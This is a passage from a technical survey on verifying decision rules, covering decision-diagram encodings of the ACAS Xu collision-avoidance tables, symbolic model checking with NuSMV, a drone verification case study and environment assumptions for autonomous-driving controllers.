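Most of this difference comes from leaving out the costs. The original table uses about 10.5 bytes per state, enough for five costs of two bytes each. A table containing only the advisory needs 3 bits per state, or 34 MB. The diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than this table, compared with 340 to 520 times smaller than the original. This reduction is still useful, and it allowed the largest diagram to fit into the 4 MB of on-chip memory in a programmable circuit (FPGA).

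For the speed tests, Boniol and colleagues ran 10 million random encounters on the largest diagram. The times are in microseconds:

| Hardware | Table, average | Neural network, average | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 123 | 1.58 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | too large | 514 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | too large | 71.6 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
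| RISC-V board | too large | 279 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | too large | 199 | 3.1 | 188 |
| FPGA | not tested | not tested | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The 123 microseconds for the table probably include reading from disk, because they seem too long for a lookup in main memory, which takes well under one microsecond. The longest times for the diagram probably come from interruptions by the operating system, because evaluating four diagrams takes at most 4 × 32 = 128 tests, counting the two selector variables. The longest time was also close to the average on the FPGA, where the code ran without an operating system.

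ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, updates its advisory about once a second, so even the slowest of these averages is fast enough for one intruder. Speed matters more with many intruders. Julian and colleagues mention encounters with up to 30, which can require hundreds of evaluations per second. The diagrams cannot handle these encounters because of the missing costs.

### The comparison with neural networks

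Earlier attempts to shrink the tables used neural networks to approximate the costs. Julian and colleagues trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, which together take up less than 3 MB. Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the corresponding tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn.

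These percentages probably overstate the error of the approximation, because the networks seem to imitate an earlier version of the system. The table Julian and colleagues used for training had 120 million states, counting all previous advisories, while the tables in the 2026 study have 449 million. A single large network trained to preserve the best advisory agreed with the table from Julian and colleagues on 90% to 94% of turns.

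One way to correct a network is to add a "safety net", a small table that stores the right advisory for every grid state where the network is wrong. Boniol and colleagues report 65 MB or more per table for a network with its safety net, which makes the diagrams look far better. But the size of a safety net depends heavily on how engineers store it. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built one for a simplified system that issues climb and descent advisories. The network and safety net together took 223 MiB, almost all of it for the stored exceptions, and they estimate that a plainer file format would reduce this to about 20 MiB. For a simplified horizontal system with fixed speeds, the total was 4.8 MiB. Nobody has yet compared a compactly stored safety net with a diagram on the same table.

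### Eleven properties

The diagrams also made it possible to check what the tables do. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had written ten properties for the neural networks and tested them with a specialised solver. Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on their five diagrams and added an eleventh.

| No. | Situation and required result | Neural networks (Katz and colleagues) | Tables (Boniol and colleagues) |
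|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | holds for 41 of 45, solver ran out of time on 4 | fails after clear of conflict, strong left and strong right |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | fails for 35 of 36 | fails after clear of conflict, strong left and strong right |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | holds for all 42 tested | holds |
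| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | holds for all 42 tested | holds |
| 5 | Intruder close, approaching from the left: strong right | holds for the one tested | fails after weak right and strong right |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | holds for the one tested | holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | solver ran out of time on the one tested | fails after weak left and weak right |
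| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | fails for the one tested | holds |
| 9 | Intruder near, even if the previous advisory was weak right: strong left | holds for the one tested | holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | holds for the one tested | holds |
| 11 | Intruder behind, flying the same way and no faster than the ownship: clear of conflict | not tested | holds |

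Property 11 compares two variables, since the intruder's speed must not exceed the ownship's. Boniol and colleagues present such relational properties as an advantage over neural network verification, which typically uses a separate interval for each input. However, the solver of Katz and colleagues accepts any linear condition on the inputs, including this one. Diagrams do have an advantage for non-linear conditions, such as "the predicted miss distance is below 4,000 feet". A program can evaluate any such condition for each grid state and store the answers as a diagram, although that diagram may be large.

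### Is the table wrong, or the property?

Four properties fail on the tables. Boniol and colleagues confirmed each counterexample in the original tables, so the encoding did not cause the failures. They conclude that the reference system violates properties proved for neural networks. They ask whether the tables or the properties should be treated as correct, but the conflict is smaller than their conclusion suggests.

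Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 and 7 with a network for the previous advisory "clear of conflict", and the table for that advisory satisfies both. The two properties fail only after previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues did not test them.

Properties 1 and 2 are about costs, which the diagrams do not contain, so the researchers must have checked something else, but the paper does not explain how it translated the properties. Their results are identical, as they would be if both had become "the advisory is clear of conflict", which is a much stronger requirement. Both properties apply when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, fast enough to cover that distance in 49 seconds. If the intruder is straight ahead, an early turn may be reasonable.

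Property 5 looks like a badly chosen test. It covers distances between 250 and 400 feet, and it was tested on the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, define a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet without vertical separation. The event the system should prevent has therefore already happened, and it is unclear why one particular turn should still be compulsory.

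Property 7 is harder to dismiss because a strong turn seems unnecessary when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. This may be an oddity in the tables, or the designers may have had a reason for it. The diagram cannot show which is true, but it identifies the exact states for an expert to examine.

For property 8, the error is in the network. Katz and colleagues noticed that their counterexample disagreed with the lookup table and planned to retrain the network. Checking the complete table confirms that the property is sound.

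### Could a program simply read the table?

Boniol and colleagues describe verification on the tables themselves as "computationally prohibitive", which is hard to accept. A program that tests a million states per second would get through all five tables in seven and a half minutes, and testing a few inequalities per state should be much faster. Building the diagrams already requires reading every entry, as does the researchers' test of the C code. Christensen and colleagues went through every grid state of their simplified systems, about 4 million for each of nine networks, and had to run a neural network for each state. The 2026 study gives no times for its property checks, so it offers no evidence that the diagrams were faster.

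The diagram is also small enough to go on board, so engineers verify the same decision logic that the aircraft uses. It stores all violations of a property as one object, so a program can count them, compare them with the violations in an older version, or combine them with further conditions.

The main advantage of decision diagrams is that a program can build them directly from formulas, even for rules that nobody can write out as a table. ACAS Xu is not such a rule, because it began as a table and its designers had already enumerated all the states. It does show that diagrams can represent a large real decision rule exactly.

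### Between the grid points

The check covers only grid states, and some properties cover very few of them. If the 39 directions are evenly spaced, they are more than 9 degrees apart. Property 3 allows the intruder to be at most 3.4 degrees from straight ahead, so it covers at most one direction, and likewise at most one relative heading. The distance must also be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, and if the grid has no distance in that range, the property holds only because it applies to no states. The paper does not report how many states each property covers. By contrast, a proof by Katz and colleagues covers every real-valued input in the region, which explains why their solver needed 50 hours to prove property 6 for a single network.

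Rounding to the nearest grid state can also move an intruder out of the region that the program checked. For example, an intruder at 1,790 feet might be rounded to 2,000 feet, which is outside the region. Engineers can prevent this by widening the region by half a grid step on every side before they run the check.

That remedy fails if the system blends the costs of neighbouring states, as ACAS X does according to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*. Suppose turning left costs 0 at one grid point and 10 at the next, turning right costs 10 at the first and 0 at the second, and "clear of conflict" costs 4 at both. Halfway between them, each turn costs 5 and "clear of conflict" costs 4, so the system advises no turn, although a turn is best at both grid points.

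The same arithmetic explains why the diagrams cannot handle several intruders. If one intruder is in the first state and another in the second, ACAS Xu adds the two costs for each advisory or takes the higher one. Both methods select "clear of conflict". The diagrams return "left" for one intruder and "right" for the other, and do not contain the costs needed to choose between them. Uncertain sensor readings cause the same problem with a single intruder, because ACAS Xu averages the costs over several possible states. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

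The system may also change the costs just before it uses them. In the version Julian and colleagues describe, it adjusts them after a strong turn to make "clear of conflict" and weak turns less likely, so that it does not end an alert too early. The 2026 study mentions no such step. If the aircraft applies one, its advisories can differ from those in the diagrams.

### What happens after the advisory

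A correct advisory can come too late to prevent a near collision. In property 3, two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and fly towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves an ownship flying at 980 feet per second about 22 feet sideways, far too little to keep the aircraft 500 feet apart. All five tables satisfy the property, but a near collision still follows if the aircraft are at the same height.

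Bak and Tran analyzed whole encounters, rather than single advisories, with the neural networks choosing the advisories. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that keeps flying straight. They still found near collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing. In one, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. They could prove safety only for restricted speeds, such as an ownship speed of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports a similar analysis that took about 12 days and proved 90.3% of the possible starting states safe. These results for the networks do not show that the original tables fail in the same encounters, but checking properties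 of single advisories would not reveal such failures in either the networks or the tables.

### What would carry over to a car

A driving rule that exists as a table could go through the same steps. The cruise controller is a good candidate because its state resembles part of the ACAS Xu state. Engineers could build the diagrams, check for gaps and conflicts, test the traffic rules, and compare the generated code with every line of the table. The controller has only about 300,000 states, so they could also run all these checks on the table itself, and the diagram would mainly save memory.

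Just as each advisory depends on the previous one, a car's decision layer usually takes its current manoeuvre into account, so that it does not switch back and forth between lanes. Properties 5 and 7 held after some advisories and failed after others, so a driving property that holds while the car keeps its lane still needs checking when the car is signalling or already changing lanes.

The method is harder to carry over to several road users, because ACAS Xu considers one intruder at a time and merges the costs afterwards. On a three-lane motorway, a lane change may depend on six vehicles, one ahead and one behind in each lane. With 6 bits for each distance and 4 for each speed, they need 60 bits, and a table with 2⁶⁰ entries is too large to compute or store. Engineers would have to write the rule as formulas and build the diagram from those. The diagram's size would depend on how far the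 rule treats the six vehicles separately. A test such as "this gap is sufficient", applied to each vehicle in turn, adds only a few nodes per vehicle if the variable order keeps each vehicle's bits together. A rule that weighs all six against one another could need a diagram too large to build.

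## Checking sequences of decisions by computing all reachable states

Symbolic model checking shows whether each decision leaves the vehicle enough room for the next one, which checking decisions one at a time does not. It computes every state the vehicle can reach, given its decision rule and a model of its surroundings, and checks whether any of them is a crash. It is called symbolic because it stores whole sets of states as decision diagrams or formulas instead of listing the states individually.

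### A rule that brakes too late

Suppose an ego vehicle is approaching an obstacle. The gap d is between 0 and 7 cells, and the closing speed c is between 0 and 2 cells per step. If a cell is 5 metres long and a step takes one second, the top closing speed is 36 km/h. The vehicle starts in state (7,0), with a gap of 7 and a closing speed of 0. In every step, the decision layer compares the gap with a braking threshold:

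- If the gap is above the threshold, c stays the same or rises by 1, to at most 2.
- Otherwise, c falls by 1, to at least 0.

The gap then shrinks by the new value of c. It cannot go below 0, which represents a collision. The model does not specify whether c stays or rises above the threshold, so the verification has to cover both cases.

With a threshold of 2, the rule passes two sensible checks on single decisions. The vehicle brakes whenever the gap is 2 or less, and it never picks a speed that uses up the whole gap if a lower speed is available. It can still crash:

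(7,0) → (6,1) → (5,1) → (3,2) → (1,2) → (0,1)

In (3,2) the gap is above the threshold, so the vehicle keeps its speed and the gap shrinks to one cell. In (1,2) it brakes, but it can only slow down to 1, so the gap shrinks to zero and the vehicle collides. It could still have avoided the collision in (3,2), but not in (1,2).

### Writing the steps as a formula

Three bits can store the gap and two bits the closing speed. To describe a step, the program uses every variable twice, once for the current state (d and c) and once for the next state (d′ and c′). The step relation T is a yes/no function of both copies, which is true exactly when the model allows a step from the first state to the second. With a threshold of 3, it is

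T = [(d > 3 ∧ (c′ = c ∨ c′ = min(c + 1, 2))) ∨ (d ≤ 3 ∧ c′ = max(c − 1, 0))] ∧ d′ = max(d − c′, 0)

The model has 24 states and therefore 576 pairs of states, of which 32 satisfy T. Since T is a Boolean function of ten bits, the program can build its diagram with the "apply" algorithm. The program also has to exclude the unused fourth pattern of the two speed bits.

The variable order usually puts each current bit next to its next-state copy, partly because the two are often closely related, like the paired bits in the comparison of two gaps. This order also makes it easier to rename next-state variables as current ones, which the program has to do after every step. With this order, renaming leaves the shape of the diagram unchanged, so the program only has to relabel the nodes (Sølvsten and van de Pol, 2025, *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory*).

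### Finding the successors of a whole set

Let S be a set of states, stored as a diagram, and let x stand for all current variables and x′ for all next-state variables. The states that the vehicle can reach from S in one step are

Next(S) = (∃x: S(x) ∧ T(x, x′)), with x′ renamed to x

Computer scientists call this operation image computation. For S = {(7,0), (6,1)}, it works as follows:

1. The conjunction S ∧ T keeps the allowed steps that start in S. There are four: (7,0) → (7,0), (7,0) → (6,1), (6,1) → (5,1) and (6,1) → (4,2).
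2. The quantifier ∃x ("there is an x") drops the starting states and keeps the end points (7,0), (6,1), (5,1) and (4,2).
3. Renaming turns the end points into a set of current states, ready for the next round.

In the second operation, the program removes a Boolean variable v by computing f₀ ∨ f₁, where f₀ and f₁ are the function f with v set to 0 and 1, respectively. It never handles the states individually, so the time and memory it needs depend on the sizes of the diagrams.

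For a large model, even the diagram for T may not fit into memory. Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, in *NUSMV*, describe how their model checker NuSMV keeps T as a list of smaller diagrams instead. In the braking model, T is the conjunction of a part T₁ that determines c′ from d and c, and a part T₂ that determines d′ from d and c′. The old speed c does not occur in T₂, so the program can eliminate it early:

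∃d: (T₂ ∧ ∃c: (S ∧ T₁))

This gives the same result without ever building T. In a traffic model, each road user could contribute its own part.

### Repeating until nothing new appears

The program starts with the set of starting states, I, and keeps adding successors:

R₀ = I
Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∨ Next(Rₖ)

Rₖ contains every state that the vehicle can reach in k steps or fewer. With a threshold of 3, the set grows like this:

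| Step | New states | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7,0) | 1 |
| 1 | (6,1) | 2 |
| 2 | (5,1), (4,2) | 4 |
| 3 | (4,1), (3,2), (2,2) | 7 |
| 4 | (3,1), (2,1), (1,1) | 10 |
| 5 | (3,0), (2,0), (1,0) | 13 |
| 6 | none | 13 |

After the sixth step, the set no longer changes. A set that an operation maps to itself is called a fixpoint. The program detects the fixpoint immediately because equal sets have the same diagram. It must eventually reach one because the set never shrinks and the model has only 24 states.

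None of the 13 states has a gap of 0, so d > 0 is an invariant and the vehicle never collides in this model. The proof covers runs of any length, although the program stopped after six rounds.

With a threshold of 2, the set also has 13 states after five steps, but one of them is (0,1). NuSMV can test the property after every round and stop at the first violation. To construct a counterexample, it finds a predecessor of (0,1) among the states from the previous round, then a predecessor of that state, and so on back to the start. The result is the crash shown above. No crash is shorter, because no earlier round contained a collision.

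Cimatti and colleagues also note that in each round, the program only needs to compute the successors of states that were new in the previous round, because it already has the successors of the others.

The number of rounds can be a problem for driving models. With steps of a tenth of a second, a one-minute manoeuvre takes 600 rounds. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, explain a shortcut called iterative squaring, which computes the pairs of states that are up to two steps apart, then four, then eight, and so on, so that about ten rounds would be enough. However, they warn that the diagrams for these pairs can become impractically large.

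Counterexamples can also be used for planning. In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) modelled a ground robot on a grid and used NuSMV to check the claim that the robot could not reach its goal without entering an obstacle. The claim was false, and the counterexample was a safe route. A separate optimisation program then calculated the accelerations needed to follow it. This method finds one safe route but does not verify a decision layer.

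### Working backwards from the crash

The program can also start from the unsafe states and look for everything that leads to them. The predecessors of a set S are

Prev(S) = ∃x′: T(x, x′) ∧ S(x′)

and the program repeats Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∨ Prev(Bₖ), where B₀ is the set of collision states. If the final set does not contain a starting state, the vehicle is safe.

In the braking model, B₀ contains the three states with gap 0, one for each closing speed. With a threshold of 3, the first round adds (1,2). The second round adds nothing, because a vehicle can only enter (1,2) from a gap of 3 at speed 2, and the rule makes it brake there. The proof is therefore complete after two rounds instead of six. It also shows that all 20 other states would be safe starting points.

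With a threshold of 2, the backward set grows from 3 states to 4, 6, 10, 15 and finally 16, when the starting state, (7,0), is added. The rule needs repair at (3,1) and (3,2), which are added in the third set, because the vehicle can enter (1,2) only from these two states.

The vehicle never enters seven of the 16 states, such as (7,2), from its starting state. Much of the computation in a backward search can go to such irrelevant states. Whether forward or backward search takes less computation depends on the model.

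### Safe, but stuck

If the obstacle is stationary, a closing speed of 0 means the ego vehicle is standing still. Once the safe version moves off, it always ends at a standstill in (3,0), (2,0) or (1,0), and the rule does not let it move again. A driver trying to pull up to the car ahead at a traffic light might be stuck three cells behind it. A vehicle that never left (7,0) would also satisfy the safety property.

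An engineer can add a creeping rule that lets c rise to 1 if the vehicle is standing still at a gap of 2 or 3. This adds the steps (3,0) → (2,1) and (2,0) → (1,1). Both lead to states that were already reachable, so the reachable set remains the same 13 states and the vehicle is still safe. To see what has improved, we need to check properties about progress.

In CTL, each time operator follows either A, which means "on every run from here", or E, which means "on at least one run from here". The table shows four properties of the rule with threshold 3.

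| Property | Meaning | Without creeping | With creeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG (d > 0) | The vehicle never collides | holds | holds |
| EF (d = 1) | The vehicle can get to a gap of 1 | holds | holds |
| AG EF (d = 1) | From every state it enters, the vehicle can still get to a gap of 1 | fails | holds |
| AF (d ≤ 3) | The vehicle gets to a gap of 3 or less on every run | fails | fails |

A model checker evaluates a CTL formula from the inside out and computes, for each part, the set of states where that part is true. EX φ ("φ can hold in the next step") is simply Prev(φ). Two more operators need a fixpoint:

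E[φ U ψ] = the smallest set Z with Z = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ EX Z)
EG φ = the largest set Z with Z = φ ∧ EX Z

To compute the smallest set, the program starts with no states and adds some in each round. To compute the largest, it starts with all states and removes some in each round. The other operators can be defined from these. For example, AF φ is the same as ¬EG ¬φ, because φ eventually holds on every run exactly when there is no run on which it stays false forever.

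To check AF (d ≤ 3), the program therefore computes EG (d > 3), the states from which the vehicle can stay more than 3 cells away for ever. It starts with the 12 states whose gap is above 3 and repeatedly removes those without a successor in the set. The set shrinks to 9, 6, 5 and finally 4 states, the ones with a closing speed of 0. The starting state is among them, so the property fails. In the counterexample, the vehicle stays in (7,0) for ever, which the rule allows because c may always stay the same.

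Both logics assume that every state has a next state. If engineers accidentally write a step relation with dead ends, a run that gets stuck before a violation does not count, and a false property may appear to hold. NuSMV can check for dead ends, and it makes sense to do this first.

### Properties of whole runs

The method for CTL does not work directly for LTL, because an LTL formula describes a whole run instead of a state. Burch and colleagues solve this by adding variables to the model. For a formula F p ("p eventually happens"), the program adds a Boolean variable u, which means "F p will be true in the next step". F p is then true now if p ∨ u is true, and the step relation gets an extra condition:

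u ↔ (p′ ∨ u′)

To verify F p, the program searches the extended model for an endless run that starts in a state where p ∨ u is false. If there is none, every run satisfies F p. NuSMV uses a similar translation. Each temporal operator adds about one variable, so a long formula makes the model larger, but the diagrams may remain small.

The condition on u allows u to stay true forever even if p never happens. The program therefore accepts only runs on which, infinitely often, either p is true or F p is false.

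A fairness constraint requires something to happen again and again, and the program ignores all runs that violate it. Engineers also use these constraints to state assumptions about the world, such as the earlier assumption that the neighbouring lane becomes free again and again. An LTL formula can include fairness constraints directly, but CTL needs a special procedure that restricts A and E to fair runs.

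In the braking model, a reasonable fairness constraint is that, infinitely often, the vehicle is moving or its gap is 3 or less. This excludes the run that waits in (7,0) forever, so AF (d ≤ 3) holds. The constraint is an assumption about the part of the software that chooses between keeping and raising the speed, and someone must check that this software satisfies it.

A fairness constraint that is too strong can hide a fault. Suppose we require that, again and again, the vehicle is moving or its gap is 1. Even without the creeping rule, the program would confirm that the vehicle always reaches a gap of 1, but only because the constraint excludes every run that ends in (3,0) or (2,0), where the real vehicle would still get stuck. Engineers can detect this by using the program to check whether every reachable state has at least one fair run. Without creeping, (3,0) has none. With creeping,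 all 13 states have one, and the vehicle reaches a gap of 1 on every fair run.

### From 10²⁰ states to NuSMV

The first model checkers stored every state separately, which limited them to small systems. In the late 1980s, several groups began to use decision diagrams instead. Coudert, Berthet and Madre, for example, used them in 1989 to test whether two machines behave identically. *Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) then presented a general method for many kinds of verification. Its subtitle is "10^20 states and beyond". Examining 10^20 states one by one, at a million per second, would take about three million years.

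The longer 1992 version includes experiments on a processor pipeline, a circuit that works on several instructions at once. With 12-bit registers, the model had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. For an 8-bit version that could only perform the exclusive-or operation, the step relation needed 42,000 nodes and the verification took 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because each bit position passes just a few signals to the next. Burch and colleagues expected the diagram to become unmanageable if the circuit could also multiply.

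A large number of states therefore means that a program could not have listed them one by one, but it is a poor measure of how hard the problem was. A model with 97 independent bits has about 1.6 × 10²⁹ states, and if all of them are reachable, the diagram for the reachable set is a single end point. In a three-bit counter described by Cimatti and colleagues, the diagram for the one starting state has four nodes, and the diagram for all eight reachable states has one. Conversely, two 11-bit numbers have only about four million combinations, but the diagrams for their product were already impractical in Bryant's experiments.

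For driving models, the number of states also depends on how finely the engineers divide distances and speeds. Measuring one gap in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the number by 100 without adding any new kind of traffic situation. The size of the largest diagram and the computing time are more informative than the number of states. In 150 benchmark runs by Sølvsten and van de Pol, who selected models that their program could solve, no diagram exceeded two million nodes, or 48 MiB. Other models in the same study produced sets of states whose diagrams had more than 30 million nodes. Ordinary programs become several orders of magnitude slower when their diagrams no longer fit into main memory. Sølvsten and van de Pol's program can work from disk, but it is about ten times slower than ordinary programs when memory is sufficient.

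In *NuSMV 2*, Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues describe NuSMV as a rewritten and extended version of SMV, the original model checker based on BDDs. NuSMV 1.0 dates from 1998. Its developers list early applications of symbolic model checking, including memory protocols for multiprocessor computers, a railway interlocking system and part of the requirements for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on most commercial aircraft in the United States, but no road vehicles. NuSMV's successor, nuXmv, described by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues in *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker*, can also handle integers and real numbers without a fixed range.

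A model checker is itself a program and may contain errors. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a checker that provides evidence for its own answers. It records every diagram operation it performs, and a second, much simpler program tests this record without repeating the work. For the test, both programs translate Boolean functions into polynomials, so that x₁ ∨ x₂ becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and compare their values at random points from a very large range of numbers. Two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so the second program almost certainly detects a wrong result. In the experiments, its probability of missing an error was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, and it took at most 3.6 seconds. However, the main checker was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV. The test covers only the calculation, so it would not detect a mistake in the traffic model.

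### Five model checkers on one drone

*Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, a 2020 experience report by Dinh and Holvoet, tests how well model checkers handle a real decision layer. Instead of a car, it studies a drone that inspects electricity pylons. The drone's decision rule runs on a DJI Matrice 100. Several times a second, the rule reads 16 variables, such as whether the drone is flying and whether the battery is low, and selects one of 17 actions, such as taking off, landing or notifying the operator. The variables have 221,184 possible combinations, which implies that 13 of them have two values and three have three.

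The drone has to satisfy four properties:

1. It always lands in a landing zone.
2. It never flies without permission.
3. It notifies the operator of problems such as a low battery or a blocked path.
4. Under normal circumstances, it eventually completes the inspection.

None of the properties can hold in every possible environment. For instance, the drone cannot send a message over a broken link. Dinh and Holvoet therefore added assumptions about the environment one at a time until each property held.

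They compressed the rule into one logical formula per action and modelled it for five programs. ProB, SPIN and TLC store states individually. NuSMV uses decision diagrams. Alloy turns the problem into a formula for a SAT solver and searches for violations of up to 50 steps. Each program had 20 minutes per property. Dinh and Holvoet also tested a small version of the rule with 6 variables and 64 combinations, for which property 2 did not apply. These are the times in seconds to verify each property once all assumptions were in place:

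| Rule and property | ProB | SPIN | TLC | Alloy | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, property 1 | 1.686 | no result | 1.121 | 0.419 | 0.009 |
| Small, property 3 | 1.618 | 0.505 | 1.108 | 0.372 | 0.010 |
| Small, property 4 | 31.260 | no result | 1.367 | 0.554 | 0.012 |
| Full, property 1 | no result | no result | no result | 1.028 | 0.582 |
| Full, property 2 | no result | no result | no result | 1.332 | 0.016 |
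| Full, property 3 | no result | no result | no result | 1.968 | 0.016 |
| Full, property 4 | no result | no result | no result | 4.013 | 0.575 |

Without the assumptions, ProB and TLC could not even find a counterexample to the full rule. SPIN found one for property 1 after 2 minutes and 43 seconds.

The number of possible steps explains the failures better than the number of states and actions, which is Dinh and Holvoet's explanation, because 221,184 states are not many for a computer. Before any assumptions are added, their model lets every variable take any value in every step, so any state can follow any other. This gives about 49 billion possible steps, and a program that went through them one by one would have to examine 40 million per second to finish in 20 minutes. For a decision diagram, this is the easiest case, because the step relation has no conditions. Each assumption then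 adds a fairly simple condition.

This does not explain why SPIN failed on the small rule, which has at most 4,096 steps. The cause is probably the long LTL formula. For SPIN, Dinh and Holvoet put the assumptions into the formula, in the form "if the assumptions hold, then the property holds", and SPIN has to convert this formula into a separate machine before it can search. SPIN might have done better with a different model, and Dinh and Holvoet do not claim that their models are the best possible.

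It also helped that the NuSMV model defines the 17 actions as abbreviations for formulas, whereas the models for ProB, SPIN and TLC store each action as a separate variable. The state determines the actions, so the abbreviations do not reduce the number of reachable states, but they keep 17 variables out of the diagrams.

Alloy's results are weaker than NuSMV's because they rule out violations only within the first 50 steps. If a step is one decision cycle of a tenth of a second, 50 steps cover only five seconds of flight. But the model can change many variables in a single step, so a whole mission may fit into a few steps, and a violation seems unlikely to need more than 50.

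Dinh and Holvoet warn against generalising from one case. Some support comes from a home-care robot. They report that other researchers verified more of its properties in less time after moving from SPIN to a carefully written NuSMV model. Broader evidence is scarce. Radziwiłowicz (2026), in a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, still found a lack of work comparing model checkers. The drone also suits decision diagrams particularly well, because its rule has few values per variable and its environment is almost unrestricted. Programs that store states individually can do better on models with few reachable states and few steps from each, particularly if these states form no regular pattern.

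The result probably carries over to the part of a car's decision layer that works with yes/no conditions, such as "gap sufficient" or "indicator on". The drone's rule contains no numeric distances or speeds, because other software has already reduced them to a few categories. In the braking model, the step relation has to subtract the speed from the gap, and a realistic car model would repeat such arithmetic for several road users with many more bits. NuSMV's times of less than a second for the drone do not show how long it would need for such a car model.

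## Modelling the traffic around the vehicle

The braking rule with a threshold of 3 prevents a collision, but the proof depends on a number that is not part of the rule. The model limits the closing speed to 2 cells per step, or 36 km/h. If the obstacle is a car that may be much slower than the ego vehicle, the closing speed might reach 3 cells per step (54 km/h), and then the same rule fails:

(7,0) → (6,1) → (4,2) → (1,3) → (0,2)

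In (4,2) the gap is above the threshold, so the closing speed may rise to 3, and the gap shrinks to one cell. Braking then lowers the closing speed to 2, which is still too fast. A threshold of 4 makes the vehicle safe again. It can then reach 11 states, none with a gap of 0, but it may stop 20 metres behind the obstacle.

Under a more hostile model, no decision rule can prevent a collision. If the car ahead can always brake as hard as the ego vehicle, the closing speed never falls, so the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision once it has begun to close in. Engineers therefore always verify a decision rule together with an environment model. In that model, other road users may do anything within limits, follow predicted paths, act with given probabilities, or be agents with their own knowledge and goals.

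### Free choice within limits

The most cautious model lets other road users choose their actions freely, and the verification covers every choice. For example, *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, by König, Heinzemann and colleagues, models a motorway on which the other cars choose their acceleration and lane changes freely, except that they may not make a crash unavoidable.

Engineers can start with few assumptions and add one whenever a counterexample shows behaviour that they are willing to exclude, as Dinh and Holvoet did for their drone. Each counterexample then requires a decision about whether to blame the rule or the model. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) illustrates this with a deliberately faulty controller that drives over a pedestrian crossing whenever its light is green. The model checker returned two counterexamples, based on different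 models of the pedestrian:

- The pedestrian walks on red while the car is crossing.
- The pedestrian starts on green, the lights change while the pedestrian is still on the road, and the car sets off.

Engineers could exclude the first case by assuming that pedestrians obey the lights, but then the proof would not cover the many pedestrians who do not. In the second case, both sides obeyed their lights, so the fault is in the controller, which never checks whether the crossing is empty.

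Traffic law is a natural source of assumptions about other vehicles. Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, base theirs on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty of 1968. For a lane change on a motorway, they assume that other cars may brake as hard as possible at any time and may exceed the speed limit by a set factor. The cars ahead and behind must stay in their lanes during the manoeuvre, and the ego vehicle must be able to see every relevant car. The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the relevant cars in both lanes throughout.

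Pek and colleagues also consider what happens if other vehicles break the assumptions, for instance by moving into the same gap from a third lane. The ego vehicle then looks for a way to brake that restores the safe distances within a set time. If there is none, a collision may be imminent.

They guarantee that the ego vehicle will not be responsible for any collision. For a passenger, this is weaker than a promise not to crash, and the two can conflict. Suppose the car ahead is braking at the end of a traffic jam while the car behind is accelerating. If the ego vehicle keeps its distance from the car ahead, the car behind may hit it and will be at fault. If the ego vehicle chooses a speed midway between theirs, the impact from behind is milder, but it may hit the car ahead and be at fault. Pek and colleagues recommend allowing the second option and ask legislators to settle the question.

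### Assumptions that prove too much

Every assumption removes runs from the model. If it removes the runs that end in a crash, the rule passes, even if the rule caused the crash. The braking rule with a threshold of 2 failed because the vehicle could get from (3,2) to (1,2), where it was too late to brake. If an engineer adds the reasonable-sounding assumption that an obstacle is never closer than the vehicle's stopping distance, the model no longer includes (1,2). Every crash passes through that state, so the faulty rule now passes. The run that used to crash ends in (3,2) because the assumption excludes its next state.

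*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows the same error in a more realistic model. A safety controller has to stop the vehicle before a stationary obstacle, but it allows the vehicle to accelerate if the obstacle is further away than the vehicle could travel during the next control cycle. This test is faulty because it ignores the distance needed to brake afterwards.

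Suppose a cycle lasts one second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and the vehicle is stationary one metre from the obstacle. It could travel at most one metre, so the controller lets it accelerate at 1.8 m/s². One second later, it is moving at 1.8 m/s with 10 centimetres left. Even if it brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 54 centimetres to stop.

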